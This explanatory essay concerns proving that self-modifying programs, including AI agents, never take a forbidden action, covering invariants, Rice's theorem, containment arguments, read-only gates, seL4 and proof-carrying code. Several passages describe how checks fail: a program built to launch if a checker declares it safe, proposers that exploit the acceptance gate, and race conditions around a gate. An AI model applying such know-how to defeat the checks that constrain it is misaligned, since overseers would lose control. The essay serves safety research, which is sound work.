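# Proving that a self-modifying program will never take a catastrophic action

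## What would it mean to prove that a self-modifying program never launches a missile?

A self-modifying program can change its own code, or replace itself with another program, while it is in use. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its designers intended. Verifying a self-modifying program is difficult because a proof applies to one particular piece of code, and in a year the program may be running code that its designers never read. AI safety researchers have worked on this problem since the early 2010s, because a system that improves itself might lose any restraints its designers built into it. Most of this work is mathematics about idealised programs. Its central question is whether a proof finished before the program starts can guarantee that no later version ever takes one particular catastrophic, irreversible action.

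### The launch controller

Suppose the action is launching a missile, and a single program, the launch controller, controls the only wire that can carry the launch signal. At each step, the controller receives either a request to act (run a self-test, report the silo temperature, launch) or the source code of a program proposed as its replacement. It responds to a request with an output, and it is physically able to output the launch signal. It responds to source code with yes or no. If the response is yes, the new program replaces the old one and takes over the wire. The new program then receives the next input and handles both requests and proposed replacements according to its own code.

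The program that takes over is called the successor, and the launch signal is the forbidden action. Real launch systems are built to launch under some conditions, but this one must never launch, whatever the request. An absolute ban keeps the statement to be proved short, and self-modification already makes it hard enough to prove. The set-up adapts a toy problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an online post in which the program must keep accepting chocolate.

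### What counts as a successor

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models every self-modification, even a small edit, as replacing one whole program with another. It treats an AI agent as any file that a computer can execute, such as a checkpoint (the saved numbers that a neural network has learned) together with the code that runs it. Every such file is a finite string of bits, which can serve as a number, so a code patch, a rewritten prompt and a new checkpoint all have the same form. Program number *p* is running, program number *q* is proposed as its replacement, and a procedure called a gate must halt and either accept or reject *q*. The kind of edit that led from *p* to *q* makes no difference to what *q* will do once it runs.

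Self-modifying programs already exist. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edits its own full Python codebase. In ADAS, an earlier system, one agent rewrote a single function of a different agent. This difference matters less here than it does to people who build such systems, because if the agent being revised had the launch wire, each new version of it would be a successor, no matter who or what wrote it.

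It is harder to say whether ordinary learning counts as self-modification. Readers of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing a draft paper on the subject, argued about this in the comments. One held that any agent that takes in information about the world is modifying itself all the time. Others objected that a pocket calculator's display changes while its rules stay the same, and that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a fixed table of rules and alters only the symbols on its tape. But a universal Turing machine reads another machine's rules off its tape and follows them, so nearly everything it does depends on the data, even though its own table is fixed. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine where to draw the line between a program and its memory.

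We don't need to separate code from data in the launch controller. We can treat its code and the current contents of its memory as one text. When a learning step changes the memory, it changes the text, and the new text is a successor that the old one accepted by making the change. This definition has the slightly odd consequence that even a calculator has successors, though harmless ones. But it covers everything that can alter later behaviour, including training that changes how a neural network behaves by changing its stored weights while its code stays the same.

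Building a separate machine and handing control to it also counts as self-modification. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) says that an agent delegating to a second agent runs into the same issues as a machine considering whether to rewrite its own source code. In both cases, the first agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the second might make, rather than approve a single action. *seeking collaborators*, a call for researchers to join work on this problem, notes that people usually imagine the predecessor and the successor as one agent at two times.

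### Safe programs

The natural definition is that a program is safe if it never launches a missile and accepts only safe programs. This is fine as a description, but it is circular as a definition.

Defining a safe program as one that never launches a missile and accepts only safe replacements doesn't always settle whether a program is safe. For example, a controller that refuses every request to launch and accepts only an exact copy of itself can consistently be labeled either way. If we label it safe, it meets the definition, because it never launches and the only program it accepts is safe. If we label it unsafe, it fails the definition, because it accepts an unsafe program.

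The same thing can happen with even numbers. *Appendix*, a file of proof-checker definitions on computer scientist Xavier Leroy's website, considers the rule that a number is even exactly when it is 0 or is two more than an even number. The rule works for ordinary whole numbers because counting down by twos always ends. But if we add a point at infinity, which is two more than itself, the rule permits either "infinity is even" or "infinity is not even". The rule for the controller that accepts its own copy likewise permits either answer.

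The remedy is to unroll the circle. *Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post on the chocolate problem, does it with finite chains, and the version for missiles runs as follows:

> A program X is safe if, for every finite sequence of programs that begins with X and in which each program accepts the next, no program in the sequence ever launches a missile.

"Safe" no longer appears in its own definition, so the self-copying controller now has a definite status. It is safe because its chains contain only copies of itself, none of which launches a missile.

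We can also reach the same collection of programs by elimination, starting with all programs. The first pass removes every program that launches on some request. Each later pass removes every program that would accept one already removed, and the passes continue without end. A program removed on pass *n* begins a chain of *n* programs in which each would accept the next and the last launches. The safe programs are the ones that no pass removes. Mathematicians call this type of definition coinductive. *Coinduction* (2015) explains that induction is a way of reasoning about least fixed points and coinduction about greatest ones, which here are the smallest and largest collections of programs that satisfy the circular condition. The smallest collection would leave out the self-copying controller and every other program that would accept itself.

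Finite chains are enough because any launch would come after a finite number of handovers. The definition also counts every program that the controller would accept, whether or not anyone offers it, so a controller whose gate would pass even one launching program is unsafe, even if nobody ever writes that program. This strictness matters because whatever proposes the updates may find such a program. Moser and colleagues say that, in current practice, the proposer routinely comes to exploit the gate.

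Usefulness does not come into it. A controller that crashes on every input is safe.

### Formal systems, soundness and invariants

Proving "this controller is safe" first requires a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms about the whole numbers. It can express statements about programs because programs can be encoded as numbers. A proof in such a system is a finite list of lines, each of them either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. A computer can check a proof by comparing each line with the axioms and rules, though finding a proof may take insight. Moser and colleagues also give versions of their main theorems in Lean 4, a language built for this kind of checking.

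A successful check establishes that the proof obeys the rules, but whether the conclusion is true depends on the axioms. A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements. If the axiom 0 = 1 is added to Peano arithmetic, the resulting system proves every controller safe, including one that launches on the first request, and the checker will accept all of those proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* makes the general point that proofs are only as strong as their axioms.

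A finite proof can cover a process that never ends, usually by using an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves.

If a counter starts at 4 and goes up or down by 2 at each step, we can prove that it always shows an even number. It starts at an even number. If it shows an even number at some step, we can write that number as 2*k* for a whole number *k*. The next number is either 2*k* + 2 = 2(*k* + 1) or 2*k* − 2 = 2(*k* − 1), and both are even because each is twice a whole number. Since the counter is even at the start, it is even after one step, then after two, and so on for as long as it runs. This short proof covers infinitely many steps and every possible order of ups and downs.

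MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015) presents this as the Invariant Principle, which the computer scientist Robert Floyd formulated in 1967. The text applies the principle to a robot that moves diagonally on a grid. Each move changes the sum of the robot's coordinates by −2, 0 or 2. If the robot starts at (0, 0), the sum stays even, so the robot never reaches (1, 0), where the sum is odd.

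Often a program's steps do not preserve the condition we want to prove. Suppose we want to prove only that the counter never shows 7. This is true, but "the counter does not show 7" doesn't work as an invariant, because 5 satisfies it and adding 2 gives 7. The proof has to use the stronger condition that the counter is even, which rules out 7. In their MIT lecture *State machines*, Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024) call the choice of invariant "a bit of an art".

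We can model the launch controller by treating each program as a state and each acceptance of a new program as a step to the next state. A program that never launches may still accept one that does, so proving that the current program never launches is not enough. We need the stronger property that the current program is safe, meaning that no program in any chain of acceptances starting with it launches. Each step preserves this property by definition. If X is safe and accepts Y, then putting X in front of any chain that begins with Y gives a chain that begins with X, so no program in it launches. The hard part is proving that the first controller is safe, which includes showing that it accepts only safe programs.

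### "Never launch" and "keep maximising"

Discussions of self-modification often conflate prohibitions, such as "never launch", with purposes, such as "keep making this quantity as large as possible". One might want either to survive self-modification.

A prohibition of this kind is a safety property: it states that something bad never happens, and a single finite run can refute it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

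> If σ ∉ P, then there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, the sequence formed by the first *i* states of σ followed by β is also not in P.

If the launch signal goes out at step 412, the record up to that step shows that the program has violated the property, whatever the controller does afterwards. In contrast, no finite record can refute "every status request eventually gets a reply", because the reply might still come later. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property. Proofs of safety properties rely on invariants like the evenness of the counter, whereas proofs of liveness properties need a different technique, typically a measure of remaining work that cannot keep shrinking forever.

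Maximisation is hard to check from the log of a single run. Suppose the controller has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for the program to make as large as possible. Here the number measures the missile site's state of repair. The log records what the controller did and a final score of 80. Whether it could have scored higher depends on what would have happened if it had chosen differently, which the log doesn't record.

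*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar distinction between two theoretical designs. The Gödel machine is a program that switches to a new version of itself once it has proved that switching has the highest expected utility among the available actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied chains of agents in 2013 that are not utility maximisers. Each agent proves only that creating the next one secures a fixed goal.

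A successor can meet either aim while failing the other. If it sits idle while the site rusts, it never launches, but it no longer serves the program's purpose. A successor that faithfully pursues the repair score might launch if an empty silo turns out to be easier to maintain.

### Three questions about proof

Even with the aim fixed as "never launch", it is unclear who is supposed to prove what, and the same words can describe at least three different questions.

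*Can one algorithm judge every program?* Such an algorithm would take any source code, including code written to defeat it, and always halt with the correct verdict, safe or unsafe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) splits the problem into a static part, whether a fixed system has a given property, and a dynamic part, whether a system that has the property now will still have it after the next self-modification. The split is helpful, but both parts require a single algorithm that works for all systems.

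To prove that one designed program is safe, engineers can write the controller and the proof together. They can choose a design that is easy to reason about and reject any that is not. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, relies on the point that people who verify software study particular programs, not arbitrary ones.

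*Can that program itself prove its successors safe?* Here the controller, not its engineers, has to write the proof. It must work inside the formal system the engineers gave it, on source code they never saw. The candidate may be at least as capable as the controller and may use the same formal system to judge its own successors. An engineer who trusts that system can assume it is sound and reason from there, but the controller can use only what the system itself can prove.

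These questions have different answers, and a theorem that settles one of them can leave the others open.

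## Does Rice's theorem show that such a proof is impossible?

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can judge every program correctly, even on a question as narrow as whether the program ever launches a missile. Several researchers have concluded from this that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe, but that conclusion requires a further assumption about which programs must be judged.

### A launch-checker would solve the halting problem

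Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. This question is called the halting problem. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program D that reads another program's source code and uses the algorithm to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own source code. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own source code, D would stop if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction.

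Now suppose we had a launch-checker, an algorithm that reads the source code of any controller, always halts, and tells us correctly whether that controller would ever launch. Choose any program P and an input for it, and build a controller Q with these instructions:

> On any request, run P on its input in isolation and discard whatever it outputs. If P stops, launch. Reject every proposed replacement.

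Q launches on the first request if P stops, and never reaches the launch instruction if P runs forever. (P is isolated in case it contains its own launch instruction.) We could therefore use the launch-checker's result for Q to determine whether P stops. Since P could be any program, the launch-checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no launch-checker can exist.

Q accepts no replacements, so it is safe in the full sense, covering every chain of successors, if and only if it never launches. The same argument therefore rules out an algorithm that recognises safe programs.

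*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that defeats any given checker. In the missile example, the program behaves normally until it receives one particular request. It then runs the checker on its own source code, which it can copy from memory, and launches the missiles if the checker declares it safe.

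If a controller launches on some request, we will eventually find out by simulating it on more and more requests for more and more steps. The same search can be extended to find any chain of accepted replacements that ends in a launch, but no similar search can confirm that a launch will never happen.

It follows that for every sound formal system, there are safe controllers whose safety it cannot prove. Suppose some sound formal system could prove the safety of every safe controller. For any controller, we could then run two searches side by side, one through all the proofs in the system and one for a launch. One of them would always succeed, which would give us the algorithm we have just shown cannot exist.

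### What Rice's theorem adds

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem applies to any property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

The standard proof, which Gumbau Mezquita reproduces, uses the construction of Q with a different last step. We assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, we work with the opposite property instead.) We pick a program R that has the property and build a new program that first runs P in isolation and, if P stops, runs R on the new program's input. If P stops, the new program behaves like R and so has the property; otherwise it never outputs anything and lacks the property. An algorithm that recognised the property would again solve the halting problem. For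 the property "launches on some request", R is any program that launches.

The theorem covers many questions, such as whether a program accepts only one password or whether two programs stop on the same inputs. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the source code has more than a hundred lines, which an algorithm can answer by counting them.

### The case for impossibility

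According to the AI researcher Mark Waser, a system can have unbounded learning or provable properties, but not both. It seems that a program with no limit on what it can learn could turn into any other program, and Rice's theorem rules out a general test for such properties that works on every program. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of limiting theorems and concludes that those about deduction, including Rice's, rule out guarantees of 100% security.

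*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. The paper divides containment into two tasks. The first is to decide whether running a program on a given input would harm humans, where the input may be as complex as the state of the world. The second is to block harmful runs and allow the rest. The proof uses a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary program on an arbitrary input and then executes a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm is the controller Q with harm in place of the launch, so no single algorithm can perform the first task in every case.

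To connect this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its language contains at least one harmful operation. They reject restricting the machine to a class of programs and inputs that formal verification can handle, because they think a machine within those limits could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They also observe that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a chain reaction that transmits missile launch codes, yet people use their phones and nothing has happened. They write that it is not obvious whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the containment algorithm is in effect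 unusable.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) makes a more recent version of the case, arguing from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and unpredictable behaviour.

All of these arguments apply even to programs that never change. Gumbau Mezquita extends the case to self-modification, which he models as a computable rule that turns the number of any program into the number of its successor. Whether a desirable property survives the next application of the rule is itself a property of the current program. If the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, Rice's theorem applies to this new property too, as long as some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the rule leaves its status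 unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a certificate that it will stay safe.

### Arbitrary programs and chosen programs

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Waser that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas designers can choose a program that is easy to prove things about. CSER gives Alfonseca and colleagues the same answer by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

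For one fixed controller, there is always an algorithm that gives the right verdict, either the program that prints "safe" or the program that prints "unsafe". We lack a reason to accept one verdict over the other, and a proof would provide one. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, likewise notes that Rice's theorem leaves open whether an algorithm can settle any particular case.

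The busy beaver problem shows that a problem can be undecidable in general while particular cases of it can be solved. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually stops, and leaves more symbols on the tape than any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm recognises busy beavers of every size, so the general problem is undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state machines that people believed, without proof, would run forever. In 2024, volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the whole five-state case with a computer-checked proof. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain, undecidability means that the methods must become more complex without limit as the machines get larger, but any given size may still have an answer.

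Designers can also construct an infinite collection of programs that all have the desired property, instead of picking programs one at a time. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the collection leaves out most programs, including many harmless ones.

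Suppose a gate accepts a replacement program only if it comes with a proof of safety. The gate will reject some safe programs, either because nobody has found a proof for them or because the formal system contains none. If the formal system is sound, though, the gate will never accept an unsafe program. Rice's theorem rules out a gate that accepts all the safe programs and no others, but we don't need to accept every safe program to prevent a launch.

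This changes the consequences of undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best we can hope for is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but still positive. In the launch controller, every such error can be a refusal. Rahwan's unusable algorithm also becomes usable if the old program keeps running until the checker approves the new one. If the checker never returns a result, the operators lose an upgrade. They may lose a great many, and Gumbau Mezquita counts it as a drawback of such schemes that the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

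Fox instead disputes which questions the theorem covers. He calls any set of programs a trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever a program has it, so does every other program that computes the same function. Otherwise it is syntactic. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits. A limit on running time is syntactic, because a programmer can slow any program down with pointless loops without changing its answers. Fox thinks intelligence is also syntactic, since we would hardly call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each query. If he is right, Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to infer from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can recognise a superintelligent machine.

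Fox's distinction doesn't make the launch-checker possible, because "never launches" depends only on outputs and is therefore semantic. It does suggest checking instead for a syntactic trait that guarantees a program never launches. Suppose the programming language makes every instruction that writes to the launch wire easy to spot, and running code cannot create new ones. Then a computer can check for the trait "contains no instruction that writes to the launch wire" by reading the source code, and any program with this trait never launches. A harmless program would fail the test if it had such an instruction in a line it never reaches. Some syntactic traits are undecidable, however. "Has an even number of lines and never launches" is one, because we could use a checker for it to find out whether Q ever launches, after adding a blank line if Q has an odd number of lines.

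### A program that can run any other program

Choosing one program does not answer every argument for impossibility. A universal program, which can simulate every other program, is a single fixed program, yet no algorithm can predict, for every input, whether it will stop. This is why Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be universal.

CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose programs for reasons, and a capable AI would likewise run programs that are likely to finish and help it solve its problems. This is plausible, but a tendency to run sensible programs doesn't prove that the AI will never run a dangerous one.

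Even a universal program can have properties that are easy to prove. For example, a controller could accept any program as a request, run it in isolation, and return its output with the word "report" in front, while rejecting all replacements. Since it can run any program, nobody can predict in general whether it will answer. But it never launches, because everything it sends begins with "report" and the launch signal doesn't. Undecidability affects the launch only if the arbitrary program can influence whether the launch signal is sent. HaltHarm allows this by executing the harmful routine as soon as the arbitrary program stops.

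The same controller is a counterexample to Waser's choice if we read that choice as a general law, because the programs it runs can learn anything and we can still prove one property of the whole system. The counterexample works for the missile because we can say in advance exactly which output we are forbidding, a signal on one wire. But Alfonseca and colleagues were concerned with harm to humans, which is much harder to separate from the rest of a program's output, since any report might harm somebody.

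### Does a system have to stop changing before anyone can certify it?

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification requires that a program with no outputs lack the property, but such a program does have the property "never launches". This is easy to repair, because Rice's theorem needs only one program that keeps the property under the self-modification rule and one that doesn't, and many rules provide both. The undecidability is real, and the problem is with the conclusion he draws from it.

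He states that, under the theorem's conditions, no algorithm can decide whether the successor of a program known to have the property will also have it. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, the property is that a program returns an output for every input, and the rule turns any program into one that returns an output for at most the input 0. The successor never has the property, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always right. It is undecidable whether the current program has the property, but here we already know that it does.

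He also concludes that a lasting certificate is available only if the sequence of programs eventually stops changing what it computes. We can test this with a rule that satisfies all of his conditions. Let the property be "answers every request and never launches", and let the rule build each successor as follows:

- Where the old controller answers "report *n*", for some number *n*, the new one answers "report *n* + 1".
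- Where the old controller answers "idle", the new one launches.
- The new controller copies any other answer unchanged.

For an arbitrary controller, no algorithm can decide whether this rule preserves its status, because that would require knowing whether the controller ever answers "idle". But suppose the first controller answers "report 0" to everything, its successor answers "report 1" to everything, the next answers "report 2", and so on. No two of these programs compute the same function, so the system never stops changing. Yet a one-line induction proves that none of them launches, because if a controller answers every request with a report, so does its successor.

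So the conclusion applies to an algorithm that must judge all programs, but not to a proof about one chosen starting program. A sequence of controllers that count upwards is not a general intelligence, so the example doesn't show that a highly capable system can have such a proof. It shows only that Rice's theorem doesn't rule one out. Gumbau Mezquita allows that the theorem may no longer apply if designers restrict self-modification to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, but says the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. How much it would lose depends on the particular design and doesn't follow from computability theory.

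Two further arguments in the same work depend on a narrow idea of what a verifier does. One concerns verifiers that observe a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. For each such verifier, there is a sequence of unsafe programs that behave well on every input it examines and badly on all others, so it certifies them all. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. But Gumbau Mezquita extends the point to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. A proof about source code doesn't inspect inputs one by one. The proof that the counter stays even, for example, needed only two cases.

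The other argument is that a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor, and so on. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out what an arbitrary program will do. But checking a finished proof is much easier, and the checker can be far less capable than the system that found the proof.

### Finite memory and programs that always halt

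Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. With a fixed amount of memory, the question becomes decidable. A machine with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*M* states. A checker can list the initial state, add every state the machine could move to next on any possible input, and repeat this for each new state until no more appear. The list has at most 2^*M* entries, so the process must end. If no state on the list sends the launch signal, the controller never launches. The same check covers self-modification, because the code is stored in memory and rewriting it only moves the machine to another state.

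This procedure is useless in practice because there are too many states to check. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which gives 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 2^118. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but a machine with 2^80 states has only ten bytes of memory. They add that the checking computer would have to be much larger than the one it checks, and would itself need a still larger computer to check it.

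Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps less than it seems to, because self-modification may move the system to new hardware. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can certify properties across all possible finite configurations. Even on one fixed machine, no method is fast in every case, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Both points again concern procedures that must handle the worst case. A counter with a kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, but if it starts at an even number and counts by twos, the proof that it stays even is no longer than it would be for a smaller counter.

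Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that always halt. Their simplest example is a feed-forward neural network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops. If the input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and in principle we could run the network on each one and check the output. They conclude that guaranteed halting makes other properties of a system decidable.

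Decidability here depends on the input having a fixed length as well as on the program halting. For example, a controller could receive a number *n*, run an arbitrary program P in isolation for *n* steps, launch if P has stopped by then, and otherwise reply "nothing to report". This controller halts on every request. But if requests can be of any length, and *n* therefore of any size, it launches on some request if and only if P eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide for every such controller whether it ever launches would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

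Loops can have the same effect. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), but it keeps producing tokens until it produces one that marks the end, which might never happen. Developers therefore cut it off after a set number of tokens. An agent built on the model adds a second loop that calls the model repeatedly, and this loop may have no such limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps, which they compare to mortality.

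Melo and colleagues also describe an easier method that doesn't examine the network. A separate function checks each output before it leaves the system, and if an output fails the check, the system sends a harmless substitute. In the launch controller, this function would compare each output with the launch signal and replace a match with "refused". Melo and colleagues require the model to halt because the function cannot check an output that never arrives. A ban on launching doesn't need this requirement, because a controller that hangs doesn't launch. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it is the same for any model, however large. It extends to a successor only if the successor's outputs still pass through the same function.

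## What can be proved if one part of the program never changes?

We can prove that a self-modifying program never sends the launch signal if every output has to pass through one small piece of code that blocks that signal and that nothing can rewrite. Everything else in the program can then change without limit. The blocking code has to be protected because the program's first edit might otherwise remove it.

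### A launch controller with a read-only gate

Suppose engineers divide the launch controller into two parts. The gate is a few dozen instructions in memory that nothing can overwrite. The body is everything else, including the code that answers requests, the code that installs replacements, and all the data. Only the gate connects to the launch wire. To send something, the body leaves a message in a shared area of memory, and the gate follows these instructions:

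> Copy the message into private memory. If the copy is the launch signal, send "refused". Otherwise send the copy.

A proposed replacement is now a new body. The controller may accept any body it is offered, so each successor is the same gate with a different body.

Three things describe the controller at any moment: the code *g* stored in the gate, the contents *b* of the body, and the signal *w* on the wire. Let *G* be the gate's original code and *L* the launch signal. The invariant is:

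> *g* = *G* and *w* ≠ *L*

This is true at the start, when the engineers have installed *G* and the wire carries no signal. Each later step is taken by either the body or the gate.

- A step by the body may turn *b* into anything at all, including a completely new program. It changes neither *g* nor *w*, so the invariant still holds.
- A step by the gate follows the instructions above, because *g* = *G*. The gate sends either "refused" or a copy that it has just found to differ from *L*, so *w* ≠ *L*. None of its instructions writes to its own code, so *g* = *G* still holds.

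By induction, the invariant holds after every step, and no launch ever occurs. Since every successor has the same gate, the proof covers every chain of successors. The controller therefore meets the full definition of safety, even though it accepts every replacement.

The first half of the invariant is necessary because "the wire does not carry *L*" is also true of a controller whose gate somebody has just rewritten, and that controller may launch at the next step. In the same way, "the counter does not show 7" was true of a counter showing 5.

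The proof never asks what the body will do, so Rice's theorem causes no difficulty, even if somebody wrote the body specifically to cause a launch. But the proof does rely on several assumptions about everything around the body:

1. The engineers installed exactly the gate code that they analysed.
2. Nothing except the gate can put a signal on the wire.
3. Nothing can write to the gate's code or its private memory. This includes devices such as network cards, which can often write to memory without involving the processor. It also means that the body cannot change the settings that make the memory read-only.
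4. The processor executes the gate's instructions as its manual describes.
5. No message except *L* launches the missile, and neither does any series of such messages. If the missile also responded to "lau" followed by "nch", the gate would let both halves through.

The private copy matters because of the third assumption. If the gate checked the message in shared memory and then sent it from there, a body running at the same time could replace the message with the launch signal between the check and the send.

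### The proof of the seL4 kernel

A factory can make a chip read-only, but most software relies on an operating system to keep one program from overwriting another. The kernel is the part of the operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undo every other protection. If the gate and the body run as two programs on one computer, whether the third assumption holds depends largely on the kernel.

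Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, gave the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel is correct. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves as much as possible, including most device drivers, to ordinary programs. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in every situation, and proved that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop.

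The proof treats the programs that run on the kernel much as the induction above treats the body. In the mathematical model, a step by a user program can make any change to the memory that the program can access. The theorem therefore holds for every possible program, including malicious ones, without anyone having to examine them.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the kernel's start-up code and the management of the processor's caches were correct. By 2009 they had also proved that the kernel's system of access rights was secure, but only for a high-level model not yet connected to the C code. The main theorem alone therefore did not establish that one program could never write to another's memory without permission. According to Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified*, the group has since extended the proof to high-level security properties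 and to binary code, the form in which a processor runs a program. Trustworthy Systems also says that an automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker at moderate optimisation levels, so nobody has to trust the compiler or linker. The remaining assumptions concern the caches, the handwritten assembly and the start-up code, which people have reviewed by hand.

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. Much of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, because every part of the kernel has to preserve them, including parts that seem unrelated.

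Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 others before the verification began in earnest.

### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

The read-only gate prevents a launch, but it doesn't keep the controller working, since the body might install a successor that crashes on every request. There may also be no single place to put the gate if several parts of the body need direct access to the wire. In either case, the engineers can instead make the part of the program that installs replacements read-only and have it check each replacement before it runs.

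George Necula and Peter Lee developed a technique for this in the 1990s, called proof-carrying code, so that an operating system could run code from strangers. It works as follows:

1. The receiver publishes a rule, such as "never send the launch signal", and a fixed procedure that turns any program into a mathematical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the rule.
2. The sender writes a program and proves the statement for it.
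3. The receiver applies the procedure to the program that actually arrived, and checks that the proof is valid and ends in the resulting statement.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs without further supervision.

For example, suppose a new body answers the request "temperature" with "report" and a number, and everything else with "idle". The statement to prove is that neither "idle" nor "report *t*", for any number *t*, is the launch signal. If the launch signal is "launch", the proof only has to compare first letters.

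The receiver doesn't need to trust the sender. A proof about some other program will fail in the third step, because the procedure will produce a different statement from the one that was proved. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer matches the program or the altered program still obeys the rule.

The guarantee for successors again follows by induction. The engineers prove that the first body never launches, and the fixed installer accepts a new body only with a valid proof that it never launches. If the formal system is sound, every body that runs obeys the rule. The guarantee depends on this soundness, which was hardly an issue for the read-only gate because that proof uses only two cases and elementary logic.

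It also matters that the installer is outside the body. Because the installer evaluates every successor, a proof about a candidate doesn't have to show that the candidate would evaluate successors correctly.

Google DeepMind now uses this division of labour with AI systems as the senders. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues verified security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. One AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if the small core of the Lean proof checker confirmed it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions. An error in the proof would make the check fail, but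 people have to trust the 26,000 lines because an error there could make the theorem meaningless.

### Reducing infinitely many states to three

A proof about a candidate can be short even if the candidate has infinitely many possible states. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in AI, made this point in a 2013 forum debate about self-modification research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. He proposed grouping the states into finitely many classes and drawing an arrow from one class to another whenever some state in the first can move to some state in the second. A computer can then search this small diagram.

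Suppose a proposed body contains the counter from earlier, which starts at 4 and goes up or down by 2 at each request. The code also contains a launch instruction left over from testing, which runs only when the number is 7. We can sort the states into three classes:

| Class | Examples of steps | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 4 → 6, 10 → 8 | Even |
| Odd, but not 7 | 11 → 13, 5 → 7 | Odd, but not 7; Seven |
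| Seven | 7 → 9, 7 → 5 | Odd, but not 7 |

The search starts from the class Even because the number starts at 4. The only arrow from Even leads back to Even, so the search ends at once without reaching Seven, which shows that the body never launches.

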